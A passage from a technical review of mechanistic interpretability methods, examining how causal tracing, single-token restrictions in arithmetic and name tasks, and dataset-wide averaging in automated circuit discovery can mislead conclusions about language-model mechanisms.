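| Heuristics | little or none | 20% |

For exact recall, the first conclusion holds, with an even stronger effect than in the original study, but the second does not. The paper gives the fall for exact recall as "15% to 45%", which in context seems to mean 15%, compared with the 45% that Geva and colleagues measured. Saynova and colleagues suggest that the earlier figures average over exact recall and guesswork. An equal mix of the two would give falls of 60% and about 33%, close to what Geva and colleagues found, although the peaks may come in different layers.

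In the heuristics set, blocking the subject made the answer more likely when it came from prompt bias, as one would expect if the model was answering from the wording of the question. When the answer came from name bias, blocking the subject slightly lowered its probability.

### Limits of the sorted datasets

The filters miss some shortcuts. GPT-2 XL can't have memorised facts about invented subjects, yet it made 1,771 confident predictions about them that the filters did not trace to a shortcut. For instance, it linked the invented "Nina Schopenhauer" with philosophy, probably through the philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer. More than half of these predictions (938) were about invented capital cities, for which the name filter does not work. Similar shortcuts may remain in the exact-recall set, though its popularity and correctness requirements should reduce their number.

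The datasets are also specific to each model. GPT-2 XL's 1,322 exact-recall prompts express only 191 different facts, many in several wordings, so they are not 1,322 independent cases. Llama 2 7B has 580 such facts and Llama 2 13B has 601. Causal tracing gave essentially the same results on both Llama models as on GPT-2 XL.

The comparison also depends on how confident the model is. The main results use the prompts in each set with the highest predicted probabilities. On the prompts with the lowest, restoring activations at the last token had larger effects. Saynova and colleagues say that their method of detecting confident predictions may need improvement, or that models may work differently when they are unsure. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) controls for confidence when it compares traces of diffusion models, which fill in hidden words instead of writing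 from left to right, with those of ordinary models. It uses facts of similar probability for both. The peak at the subject was still weaker in the diffusion models, so a difference in confidence did not explain the weaker peak.

The four sets also differ in more than the mechanism they are meant to isolate. The subjects are popular in one set, obscure in another and invented in a third, while the fourth consists of generic sentences from Wikipedia articles. A small neural network trained on the causal-tracing results could tell which set a GPT-2 XL prompt came from about 73% of the time, where chance is 25%. Saynova and colleagues see this as a possible way to identify how a model reached an answer. But the network may have learned to detect how familiar the subject's name is, and it recognised only 138 of 250 guesswork prompts.

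Causal tracing results also depend on how the subject is corrupted, which sorting the prompts does not address. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, built 145 pairs of similar factual prompts and compared two ways of corrupting the subject in GPT-2 XL: adding noise, and replacing the subject with another, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower. The MLP peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement, where it hardly stood out. They suspect that noise puts the model in a state that ordinary text never produces, but they do not claim that the noise results are an illusion. Saynova and colleagues kept the original noise settings, so it is unclear how high the exact-recall peak would be with replacement.

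*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) also reports that the pattern is less stable than Meng and colleagues described, and that many individual factual prompts do not show it.

### Later models and wrong answers

Later research has questioned whether the MLP finding applies to other models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) traced factual recall in 17 models. In the GPT and Llama models, the early MLP layers mattered most at the last subject token, as expected. In the Qwen models, including a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, the early attention layers mattered more.

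One of their checks did not confirm the difference. When they cut off the attention layers that had seemed important in Qwen, the effect barely changed. They concluded that this method suppresses attention too weakly. A stronger intervention, setting the outputs of five neighbouring layers to zero, supported the original finding.

Choe and colleagues used 100 CounterFact sentences that the models completed correctly, and did not separate recall from shortcuts. Since models differ in which facts they know and which shortcuts they use, a Qwen model may reach its correct answers through a different mix of mechanisms than a Llama model does. The difference in attention could come from the architecture, as Choe and colleagues propose, or partly from this difference in mechanisms. Running both families on prompts sorted as in PRISM would help separate the two explanations.

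In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) asked whether wrong answers can come from the same process as correct ones. Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago" in training text. This association gives the right answer to a question about where he studied and the wrong answer to one about where he was born.

One study asked Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B 12,293 factual questions each. For every wrong answer, it blocked attention to the subject of the question and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, the study classed the error as driven by an association with the subject. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 errors of this kind and 7,381 other errors.

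Disrupting the same parts of the model affected the correct answers and the association-driven errors in similar ways, and affected the other errors much less. Cheang and colleagues point out that this similarity follows partly from the definition, because they had sorted the errors by how strongly they depended on attention to the subject. They rely more on separate interventions at the subject's tokens and at the last token of the prompt, which gave the same result. Methods that try to detect false answers from a model's activations also did much worse on the association-driven errors. For Llama, they scored 0.48 to 0.69 on these errors and 0.86 to 0.93 on the others, where 0.5 is chance.

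Cheang and colleagues still class every correct answer as recall of a fact. This seems too simple. Their threshold is the average dependence on the subject among correct answers, so some correct answers must fall below it, where wrong answers would count as unassociated. Some of the correct answers below the threshold may be the guesses and prompt-driven completions that PRISM was designed to separate.

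Shortcuts based on names still work in current models. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) tests how well models infer voters' ethnicity from their names. Accuracy held up for people who registered after the models' training data ended and for invented names that appear in no voter file, so remembering individual voters cannot explain the result. Correct answers about real voters alone would not show whether a model had remembered their ethnicity or inferred it from their names.

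Models that write out their reasoning before answering can also work out a correct answer from related facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) describes how a model might recall that the band Oasis formed in Manchester, and that the Boardwalk was a well-known music club there that hosted early gigs by new bands. The model could then name the right club without having stored that particular fact about Oasis. PRISM has no category for such answers because it tests only the next word a model predicts.

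## Names, numbers and answers of a single token

PRISM scores only the next word that a model predicts. Most circuit studies also require the names and numbers in the prompt to be single tokens. This limits which people and sums a study can include. These limits come from the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), not from the task.

### How tokenizers split names and numbers

Many tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the two neighbouring pieces that occur together most often in a large collection of text, until the vocabulary is full. Names that are common in the collection become single tokens, while rare names stay in pieces, as do many names from other languages if the collection is mostly English.

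Like Wang and colleagues, Mueller and colleagues used common English first names in their IOI dataset. They checked that each of the 166 names was a single token for all four of their models.

Tokenizers vary more in how they handle numbers. Llama 3 8B has a token for every number from 0 to 999. The tokenizer in one early study split integers above 300. Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 use one token per digit, so 13 takes two.

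### What a fixed length makes possible

A one-token item gives the researcher one position to patch and one set of logits to read. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) relied on this throughout *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. Every prompt they used to find their circuit has four tokens, such as "226", "–", "68" and "=", so they could replace the activation at "=" in one prompt with the activation at "=" in any other, and average the activations at each position over all their prompts. They also trained a simple classifier to read the answer from the activations, out of 1,000 possibilities. They would have to redesign these methods if "=" could be the fifth or seventh token, or if the model wrote its answer in several steps.

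Datasets no longer need one-token items just to keep examples aligned. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) uses dataset schemas, which label spans of varying length so that "war" and "Black Plague" can fill the same slot.

Answers of several tokens raise a harder problem because people usually add from right to left, carrying as they go, but a language model writes from left to right. Changing the last digit of one operand can change the first digit of the answer, as in 4,999 + 5,000 = 9,999 and 4,999 + 5,001 = 10,000. A model that writes the answer in several tokens therefore has to account for carries from later digits before it writes those digits. A model that writes the answer as one token chooses all the digits at once, so experiments with one-token answers can't show how a model handles carries when it writes from left to right.

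### Half of all additions

For Llama 3, the restriction means that both operands and the result must lie between 0 and 999. There are 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000 ordered pairs of operands. A sum s can arise in s + 1 ways, so the number of pairs with a sum of at most 999 is

1 + 2 + … + 1,000 = (1,000 × 1,001) / 2 = 500,500

The other 499,500 pairs have sums of 1,000 or more. These are exactly the additions that carry into the thousands.

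| Carry | Among all 1,000,000 additions | Among the 500,500 that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Units to tens | 450,000 (45.0%) | 222,750 (44.5%) |
| Tens to hundreds | 495,000 (49.5%) | 222,750 (44.5%) |
| Hundreds to thousands | 499,500 (49.95%) | 0 |

The restriction hardly affects the lower carries. Researchers still have plenty of prompts to test whether a model carries from the units to the tens. But results on these prompts can't show how the model handles the carry into the thousands. It might handle that carry like the others, by a separate method, or not at all, and its answers and activations on the remaining 500,500 additions could be identical in all three cases.

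Nikankin and colleagues give the range for Llama 3 8B as 0 to 1,000 instead. That would add 999 sums that carry into the thousands, from 1 + 999 to 999 + 1, all equal to 1,000. They sampled 100 prompts per operation to find the circuit, so they would have drawn 0.2 of these sums on average.

Multiplication loses far more pairs. Only 9,052 of the million pairs, or 0.9%, have a product below 1,000, and none of them multiplies two three-digit numbers. Naganna and colleagues started with 2,520 multiplications, and their correctness filter left 528 in symbols for their smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B. Any account of multiplication based on such a pool mostly covers products that a model could plausibly have memorised.

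### From a route to a bag of heuristics

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) ran the first detailed causal study of arithmetic in pretrained language models, *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*. They used numbers from 1 to 300, because the tokenizer split larger ones into several tokens, and required the result to lie in the same range. For addition, that leaves 44,850 of 90,000 pairs. Each question, such as "How much is 25 plus 7?", followed one of six templates and came after two solved examples.

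Stolfo and colleagues patched the output of every attention layer and MLP layer at each token, mainly in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Attention layers in the middle of the model and MLP layers around layer 20 had large effects at the last token. To find out which of these layers represent the result, they compared pairs of questions with different operands but the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. With these pairs, the effect of the MLP layers around layer 20 fell sharply, while that of the attention layers hardly changed. They concluded that attention carries the operands to the last token, where the MLP layers compute the result.

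This control could have contradicted their hypothesis, and the result is good evidence about the route the information takes. But the route ends at the last token of the prompt because the whole answer is the next token. If an answer needs three tokens, the model predicts them at three positions, and the experiment does not show whether it computes the sum once or recomputes it at each step.

Nikankin and colleagues then asked what the MLP layers compute. They studied Llama 3 8B in most detail and reported similar results for Llama 3 70B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J. They used only one-token numbers and prompts that the model answered correctly. Their circuit had an average faithfulness of 0.96 over the four operations, and about 200 neurons in each middle or late MLP layer were enough to produce the right answers.

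Nikankin and colleagues checked each of these neurons against simple patterns. One neuron, for example, is strongly active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the tokens in that range. Others respond when an operand is even or when both operands lie in a certain range. An automatic test assigned 91% of the important neurons to at least one pattern. Each neuron moves the model only slightly towards the answer, and Nikankin and colleagues call the combined set a "bag of heuristics".

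Interventions support this account. Switching off all neurons of one type reduced accuracy on prompts that fit that type's pattern by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and usually affected other prompts less. Nikankin and colleagues also compared 50 prompts that the model got wrong with 50 that it got right. The failed prompts had more matching neurons on average, but these neurons raised the score of the right answer slightly less.

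Nikankin and colleagues conclude that language models add and subtract with neither a robust algorithm nor pure memorisation. The models' errors are evidence against a robust algorithm even within the restricted range, since a reliable algorithm would not fail on three-digit sums. However, the main alternative, column addition with carries, works on separate digits, and none of the four models receives 226 as separate digits. They acknowledge this and say that models with one token per digit might lead to different conclusions.

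### Three formats, one kind of number

In July 2026, Naganna and colleagues looked for the same heuristic neurons in arithmetic written as symbols, code and word problems. They chose Llama 3 models because their tokenizers encode each integer from 0 to 999 as a single token. In Llama 3 8B, the answer first became readable from the activations at layer 19 in all three formats. The most important neurons overlapped considerably across formats, and the shared ones usually had similar roles. The sets of patterns assigned to a neuron in two formats had an average Jaccard similarity (the number of shared patterns divided by the number found in either format) of 0.75, but only 30.6% of the neurons had identical sets in all three formats.

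The study concludes that arithmetic in language models is "largely form-invariant at the neuron level". It varied the words around the numbers but used only numbers that fit in one token. Neurons that respond to the token for 226 should respond to it in a word problem as well as in an equation. To test invariance to the form of the numbers, researchers would need to write them in words, put spaces between their digits or use numbers that the tokenizer splits.

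### Models that read one digit at a time

Part of the heuristic account cannot apply unchanged to Gemma 2 or Qwen 2.5, because they write numbers one digit at a time. In Llama 3, a neuron can raise the scores of every number token between 150 and 180. Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 have no such tokens, so a neuron could at most favour "1" as the first digit and then "5", "6" or "7" as the second.

Separate handling of digits does seem to carry over to models with whole-number tokens. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports separate groups of MLP neurons for the units, tens and hundreds, both in these models and in models with one token per digit.

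The paper also tests whether the units neurons pass on a carry. The researchers give the model 347 + 231, which equals 578 and needs no carry, and patch in the units neurons' activations from 347 + 415, which equals 762 and needs one. The answer should become 572 if these neurons supply only the units digit and 582 if they also pass on the carry. Both answers have three digits, so researchers can study this carry with one-token numbers.

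Mueller and colleagues tested the same carry in another way. They assumed a written algorithm for adding two-digit numbers, in which one variable records whether the units produce a carry. They then searched the activations for that variable. For 17 + 25, replacing the carry of 1 with a carry of 0 from 30 + 47 should change the answer from 42 to 32. The best method at its best layer gave the predicted answer in 65% of cases for Llama 3.1 and 44% for Gemma 2. They describe the Gemma results as chance and the Llama results as showing only faint signs of success.

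They suggest that the two models differ because only Llama keeps each number as a single token. They explain the weak results overall by saying that the models may have no variable for the carry, or may represent it in a form that the methods can't detect. The results therefore don't clearly support the schoolbook algorithm in either model, even though one-token datasets contain many examples of this carry.

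Other transformers do learn to carry. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) studies a small transformer trained to multiply four-digit numbers, with a space before each digit of the answer. At each space, the model's activations encode the carry that the next digit needs. The paper also cites earlier studies that found parts of a network that carry and borrow when adding and subtracting longer numbers.

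*Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* lists both Nikankin and colleagues and *Modular Arithmetic* among the studies with evidence against a carry algorithm, but treats their findings as compatible with its own. Those studies examined large pretrained models, and the paper argues that these models' training data never forced them to learn a systematic carry. This explanation is plausible, but the paper's small model was trained on a single task in a helpful format, so it shows what a transformer can learn, not what Llama or Gemma does with a ten-digit sum.

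### Scoring answers of several tokens

Mueller and colleagues included models in their benchmark that tokenize numbers differently. The answer 91, for example, is one token for Llama and two for Gemma. For Gemma and Qwen, they let the model generate as many tokens as the correct answer has digits and then required an exact match. This rule sets the length of the answer, which the model would normally have to determine itself, so a model that would have continued 91 to 912 still counts as correct. The benchmark also leaves out subtractions with negative results, to keep answers to one token where possible.

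This scoring works for measuring accuracy but not for comparing circuit-finding methods, which the benchmark does using the logit difference between two answers. Mueller and colleagues left Gemma and Qwen out of that comparison for arithmetic because they split numbers into single digits. GPT-2 small has one-token answers but got none of the additions and only 10% of the subtractions right, so Llama 3.1 8B is the only one of the four models left.

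Zhang and colleagues inherited this limitation when they tested circuits on a model's errors. For subtraction, their fixed list of candidate answers contained the numbers from 0 to 99. They could not include Gemma 2 or Qwen 2.5, because those models split two-digit numbers into more than one token. Llama 3.1 8B got 88% of Mueller and colleagues' subtractions right, Gemma 2 2B 43% and Qwen 2.5 0.5B 29%. The restriction therefore excluded the two of these models that made the most errors, the behaviour under study.

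### Years that split after the century

Greater-Than, the task that Conmy and colleagues used as their running example, depends on a year being split into two tokens. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) needed the tokenizer to split a start year such as 1732 into "17" and "32". GPT-2's tokenizer keeps many familiar recent years whole. These years do not fit the task, because the prompt has no separate token for the last two digits and the natural continuation would be another whole year.

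Haklay and colleagues point out that all the prompts also have the same number of tokens, so each position has the same meaning in every prompt. They used the task to compare two ways of finding circuits and kept only prompts with valid predictions. Zhang and colleagues needed incorrect predictions and left the task out because Hanna and colleagues had reported that GPT-2 small's top answer was always correct.

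Within this dataset, two rules give the same answer:

- **Compare the endings:** choose a two-digit ending larger than the last two digits of the start year.
- **Compare the years:** choose an ending that makes the end year later than the start year.

The two rules differ when the century changes. For "The war lasted from the year 1798 to the year 18", the first rule allows only 99, while the second allows any ending. The years in this prompt still split into two tokens, so it is the template's fixed century, not the tokenizer, that hides the difference. If the start year were a single token, the parts of the circuit that respond to a token such as "32" would have nothing to respond to, and the model would have to compare the years in some other way.

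Beyond the original sentences, Hanna and colleagues found related tasks that activate the same circuit, and concluded that the mechanism is active in diverse contexts. This is evidence that GPT-2 small reuses the components, but it does not show how the model handles whole-year tokens, because a component can be active on a prompt without making the same comparison.

### Two names that begin with the same token

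Researchers now include the single-token restriction when they describe the IOI task. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025), for example, introduces the task as having "two clauses with single-token names". No published work appears to test the IOI circuit on names of several tokens.

A constructed example shows what such a test could reveal. Suppose a tokenizer splits "Marisol" into "Mar" and "isol", and "Marvin" into "Mar" and "vin". The prompt is:

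"When Marisol and Marvin went to the store, Marisol gave a drink to"

If a model drops repeated names, it should continue with "Marvin", whose first token is "Mar". If it drops repeated tokens instead, it should avoid "Mar", which has already occurred three times, and would be left with "vin", which cannot begin the name. The Duplicate Token heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit attend to earlier copies of a token, so it is unclear which of these the model does.

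The usual measure, the logit difference between the names' first tokens, would also fail here. It is always zero because both names start with "Mar". A researcher could instead multiply the token probabilities within each name and compare the products, or supply "Mar" and compare the scores of "vin" and "isol". The second option is simpler but skips the step where the two rules differ.

### When stating the restriction is enough

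Researchers can defend the restriction as a scope condition. If they report that their numbers run from 0 to 999, readers know which inputs the results cover, just as they know which model was tested. Nikankin and colleagues state their range and warn that their conclusions may not extend to models with digit tokens. Naganna and colleagues say they chose models for their tokenizers. Neither study was wrong to work within these limits, and a claim such as "Llama 3 8B uses heuristic neurons to add numbers with sums below 1,000" has good support.

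The defence fails when a claim chooses between rival algorithms that differ only on the excluded inputs. Researchers can use one-token numbers to test for a carry from the units to the tens, as the patching experiment with 347 + 231 does, but not to decide whether a model has a general method for numbers of any length.

In arithmetic, this matters because two descriptions of the same neurons may both be accurate for short numbers. Many of the addition neurons that Naganna and colleagues found in all three formats respond to digit patterns in the result or to its remainder after division. A neuron that is active whenever the result ends in 2 could be one of many heuristics, or it could handle the units column in a digit-by-digit procedure. Both descriptions predict the same activity on every sum below 1,000. On longer numbers, a general procedure should apply the same step to further columns,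 while heuristics for 1,000 answer tokens may not work at all.

In their abstract, Nikankin and colleagues state their conclusion more broadly, writing that "LLMs perform arithmetic" with a bag of heuristics and leaving out the range of numbers they tested. From that sentence alone, a reader can't tell that the study never included a sum such as 999 + 2.

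## Averaging a whole dataset into one circuit

Even a dataset with varied prompts can mislead researchers when they combine the results for individual prompts. Automated circuit discovery averages each connection's attribution scores (estimates of its effect on the answer) over all the prompts, so it always produces one circuit. If the model solved half of the prompts with one mechanism and half with another, that circuit would combine the two mechanisms, and nothing in the result would show this.

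### What an average leaves out

Suppose a model has six connections and a dataset has four prompts. The model uses one mechanism for prompts 1 and 2 and another for prompts 3 and 4.

| Connection | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.40 |
| D | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.40 |
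| E | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.4 | −0.5 | 0.00 |
| F | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.25 |

If researchers keep the four connections with the highest averages, they get A, B, C and D. This circuit would probably do well on every prompt because it contains the main parts of both mechanisms. But the model never uses all four connections together, so they don't form a single algorithm.

Connection E raises the score of the right answer on the first two prompts and lowers it on the others, so its average effect is zero and the circuit omits it. Averaging the absolute values of its effects would keep E, at 0.45, but would hide the change in sign.

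If only one prompt in ten used the second mechanism, the averages of C and D would fall to 0.12, and the circuit would consist of A, B, E and F. This circuit might fail on every minority prompt and still meet the usual faithfulness target of 0.8, because faithfulness is also an average. Averaging the traces of factual recall hid a mixture in the same way.

### One circuit for two tasks

To see whether this happens in real models, Rai and colleagues deliberately mixed prompts from different tasks. They used IOI, addition, entity binding (finding which object is in which box) and sequence completion, in which the model continues a repeated list of names. For each pair of tasks, they searched for a circuit on 600 prompts, either all from one task or half from each, and kept the top 5% of the model's connections. They then measured faithfulness on 200 new prompts from each task. For Llama 3.1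 8B, with EAP-IG as the search method, addition and entity binding gave these results:

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither single-task circuit works on the other task, so the two tasks seem to depend on different parts of the model. Yet the circuit from the mixture is as faithful to addition as the addition circuit, and more faithful to entity binding than the entity-binding circuit. A researcher who saw only the bottom row would have no reason to suspect two mechanisms.

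Of the mixed circuit's connections, 28% appear in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. All three circuits are the same size, so the mixed circuit has fewer than half of the addition circuit's connections, yet it is no less faithful to addition. Evidently, two circuits can perform the same task equally well even if many of their connections differ.

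The mixture can be uneven. When Rai and colleagues mixed IOI and sequence completion prompts to find a circuit in GPT-2 small, the circuit did as well on IOI as a dedicated one once IOI made up 40% of the prompts. With 30% IOI prompts, it reached 88% of the dedicated circuit's performance.

With EAP-IG, the pattern held for all ten combinations of model and task pair, and no mixed circuit scored below 0.46 on either task. With EAP, the cruder method that EAP-IG extends, it held for seven of nine. In one exception, the circuit for mixed addition and entity binding in Llama scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding. Averaging can therefore also lose one of the mechanisms, and researchers would notice only if they tested the two tasks separately.

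### Variants of the same task

A single task may involve several mechanisms, as entity binding does with its three ways of retrieving an item. This is a more realistic risk than accidentally mixing addition and entity binding. Rai and colleagues looked for multiple mechanisms within a task by writing 32 variants of their four tasks. Some variants were more complex, such as IOI with three people instead of two. Others changed the syntax or the kind of label, for example by replacing the names with "Person X" and "Person Y".

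They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on other variants that differed in the same respect. They counted a transfer as failed if the transferred circuit was less faithful than the test variant's own circuit by more than a noise threshold. They estimated the threshold by resampling the test prompts, and its median was 5.6 percentage points.

| Task | Pairs tested | Transfer both ways | Transfer one way | Transfer neither way |
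|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity binding | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| IOI | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

About three quarters of the pairs come from entity binding, so the totals mostly describe that task.

Most of the failures occur in only one direction. For example, a Qwen2.5 7B circuit built from questions about the first of eight boxes had a faithfulness of only 0.27 on questions about the last box, compared with 0.93 for the last-box circuit. But the last-box circuit scored 1.22 on first-box questions, compared with 0.80 for the first-box circuit. Rai and colleagues suggest that in such cases one mechanism contains the other or the two partly overlap.

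They consider the seven pairs that fail in both directions the strongest evidence for separate mechanisms. Three compare IOI with names to IOI with letters, one in each of the three models. Another three compare questions about the last box to questions about an earlier one. The seventh compares IOI with three people to IOI with an added remark about the recipient.

Some of these failures are slight. In Qwen2.5 7B, the last-box circuit scored 0.96 on questions about the third box, and the dedicated circuit scored 1.08. This counts as a 12-point shortfall, although 0.96 matches the full model more closely. On questions about the fourth box, the last-box circuit scored 0.92 and the dedicated circuit 0.98, a gap just over the 5.3-point threshold. The failures when names change to letters are more convincing, because they occur in both directions in all three models, by 8 to 27 points.

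The thresholds may also be too low because they reflect only the choice of test prompts. A search on fresh prompts from the same variant would find a somewhat different circuit. When Rai and colleagues searched separately on two halves of one variant's prompts, the circuits shared 58% of their combined connections. The circuits in the seven pairs shared 30% to 48%, so part of the difference within each pair probably comes from the search.

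### Grouping the prompts first

Rai and colleagues propose first sorting the prompts into groups that the model seems to process with similar computations, then searching for a circuit in each group with any existing method. They call this data-driven circuit discovery.

Their version groups prompts by attribution. For each prompt, they mark the smallest set of connections that carries 99% of the total attribution. In a large model this produces about a million yes-or-no marks per prompt, which they compress to 20 numbers. K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, then groups prompts with similar numbers, without any information about which task or variant a prompt comes from.

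When the prompts came from several tasks, every group in all three models contained prompts from only one. GPT-2 small's prompts formed seven groups. The circuits from the sequence-completion groups were faithful on sequence completion but scored close to zero on almost all IOI prompts, and the IOI circuits did the reverse. When Rai and colleagues divided the same prompts at random, the resulting circuits worked on both tasks.

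The results within a single task were weaker. For the seven pairs that fail in both directions, all of the IOI prompts and 87% to 99% of the entity-binding prompts fell into groups dominated by one variant, compared with 50% by chance. The circuits from these groups clearly covered different variants in four of the seven pairs and less clearly in a fifth. Random groups showed a boundary between variants in two pairs. For the other 129 pairs, grouping by attribution did not consistently reveal more structure than random grouping.

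The researchers also helped the method in these tests by setting the number of groups to the number of variants. The automatic rule they had used for mixtures of tasks typically made ten groups where there were two or three variants. A researcher with a new dataset wouldn't know the right number in advance.

Groups with different attributions do not necessarily need different circuits. All nine pairs of sequence-completion variants transfer in both directions, yet for Llama 3.1 8B, 199 of the 200 prompts in one group were of the simplest variant, in which the final name alone determines the next one. Grouping prompts by their attributions makes the groups' average attributions differ, so finding different circuits for the groups is weak evidence of different mechanisms. The tests on held-out prompts are more informative because a circuit from one group could have worked on the others.

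### A circuit for each prompt

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, avoid averaging by tracing a separate circuit for each prompt. They start with the components that directly affect the answer's score. For each attention head among them, they look for the earlier components that cause it to attend to a particular token. They split each earlier component's output into pieces along directions that can affect the head's attention, then remove the most influential pieces until attention to that token falls below a threshold. They call the removed pieces signals and trace them back through the model in the same way. The method needs only one run of the model and no altered prompts, but it explains only why heads attend where they do.

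Franco and colleagues traced IOI prompts in GPT-2 small, Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B. The circuits formed clear clusters by prompt structure. The clusters depended strongly on name order in GPT-2 small and on smaller changes in wording in Pythia. Heads received systematically different signals in different clusters, and the researchers conclude that the clusters correspond to distinct mechanisms for identifying the recipient.

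Rai and colleagues' results for GPT-2 small also suggest that the circuit depends on the order of the names. On prompts with the giver first, a circuit found on recipient-first prompts scored 0.52, while the circuit found on giver-first prompts scored 0.85. Their attribution groups also divided roughly by name order. Wang and colleagues had used both orders in one dataset, so their circuit is an average over the two.

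But the same procedure can produce different signals. Wang and colleagues found that the S-Inhibition heads mainly pass on where the repeated name first appeared. That position differs between the two name orders even if the model handles both with the same procedure, just as a calculator holds different numbers for different sums. To decide whether the procedure changes, researchers also need to know what the signals mean. In an automated test, short descriptions fitted 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia and 31% in Gemma, so many signals still lack a reliable interpretation.

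### Different circuits for the same computation

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue that different circuits are not enough to show that a model uses different mechanisms. They kept the copying rule the same and varied only how common the words were. In each prompt, the model reads five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and it must continue with the target. The words came from one of four frequency bands, based on the model's training data, or from a control set that mixed the bands.

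Makou and colleagues ran ACDC on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using three samples of prompts for each of the five conditions, which gave 75 circuits. In every model, the connections of two circuits from the same band overlapped more than those of two circuits from different bands. This suggests some specialisation, but the difference was small. In the largest model, circuits shared 38.5% of their combined connections within a band and 36.6% between bands. Even within a band, different samples led to quite different circuits, yet each circuit did almost exactly as well on another sample from its band as on its own.

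To compare what the circuits do, they started with the connections that appear in all five conditions (the "universal core") and added connections specific to one band. If the added connections served a special mechanism for rare words, they should help much less on common words. In the largest model, the additions raised accuracy by an average of 75.6 percentage points on their own band and 73.3 points on the others. Adding the same number of random connections raised it by 1 point. Across the five models, the gain on other conditions was 81% to 97% of the gain on the band itself.

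The paper defines the added connections as unique to one band, but the accuracy gained by adding them matches the whole difference between the core and the full circuits. The additions may therefore include every connection outside the core, in which case the test effectively compared whole circuits. This would still be evidence that the circuits transfer, but not that the connections unique to each band are interchangeable.

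The claim of a shared core also needs qualifying, because the universal core alone recovers only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy in the largest model. A looser core, containing connections found in at least three of the five conditions, closes at least 99% of the gap in every model except the smallest.

Makou and colleagues also checked that their tests could detect different mechanisms. They trained small transformers on a task in which the first token determines which of two rules applies. Under one rule, the model copies a word from the prompt, and under the other it ignores the prompt and recalls a memorised answer. Six of the ten models learned both rules and passed a separate ablation test showing that the rules depended on different components. In these six, circuits for the same rule overlapped by 79% and circuits for different rules by 21%. Connections specific to one rule did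 not help with the other. The result for word frequency is therefore unlikely to be due to the tests missing large differences, though smaller or partial differences in a pretrained model would be harder to detect.

The second task, subject-verb agreement, gave similar results. For the three bands with words of matching length, a circuit's gain on other bands was 94% to 99% of its gain on its own band. Only one of the five models showed a statistically reliable advantage for a circuit's own band.

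Other evidence is weaker. Makou and colleagues patched activations between prompts from different bands, and in every model except the smallest the output followed the patched activation at least 94% of the time. But patching worked best in late layers, such as layer 23 of 24, where the last token may already carry the final answer. A successful patch there does not show that the earlier steps were the same. The results also depend on the ablation method. With mean ablation, the gain on other conditions in the largest model was only 66% of the gain on the band itself, although the difference was not statistically significant.

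### Measurements that would separate the two readings

The experiments varied different things, so both results can be right. There is no obvious reason for a model to copy rare and common words differently, while moving the question within a long list may well change which method works. The one-way transfers are harder to explain, and Makou and colleagues found them too. In their largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands reached 92.1% accuracy on common words, but circuits from the two more common bands reached only 71.7% on rare words. They attribute this to size, because the circuits for rare words were larger and contained most of the connections in the others. All the circuits that Rai and colleagues compared contained 5% of the model's connections, so size cannot explain their one-way transfers. A fixed limit could still exclude connections required for a harder variant, even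 if both variants use the same mechanism.

For any two groups of prompts, several measurements would help to decide between one mechanism and two:

| Measurement | Expected with one mechanism | Expected with two mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between the groups' circuits, compared with repeated searches within a group | about the same | clearly lower between groups |
| Faithfulness of each circuit on the other group, compared with a fresh circuit for that group | little loss | loss in both directions |
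| Adding the connections found for one group to a shared core | both groups improve | mainly that group improves |
| Ablating those connections in the full model | similar effects on both groups | mainly that group gets worse |
| Patching an intermediate result between groups, before the answer is available | the output changes as predicted | the output does not follow the prediction |

Ablation in the full model is the most direct of these tests because it shows which components the model relies on, not just what a circuit can do alone. Makou and colleagues used a version of it on their small transformers. Ablating the attention heads in the last three layers disrupted copying but left the memorised answers intact, and ablating the MLP layers there did the opposite. In pretrained models the result may be less clear, because other components can take over, as the Backup Name Movers do in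 IOI. Researchers therefore learn little if ablation has no effect, but if it harms performance on only one group, that is good evidence that the groups depend on different components.

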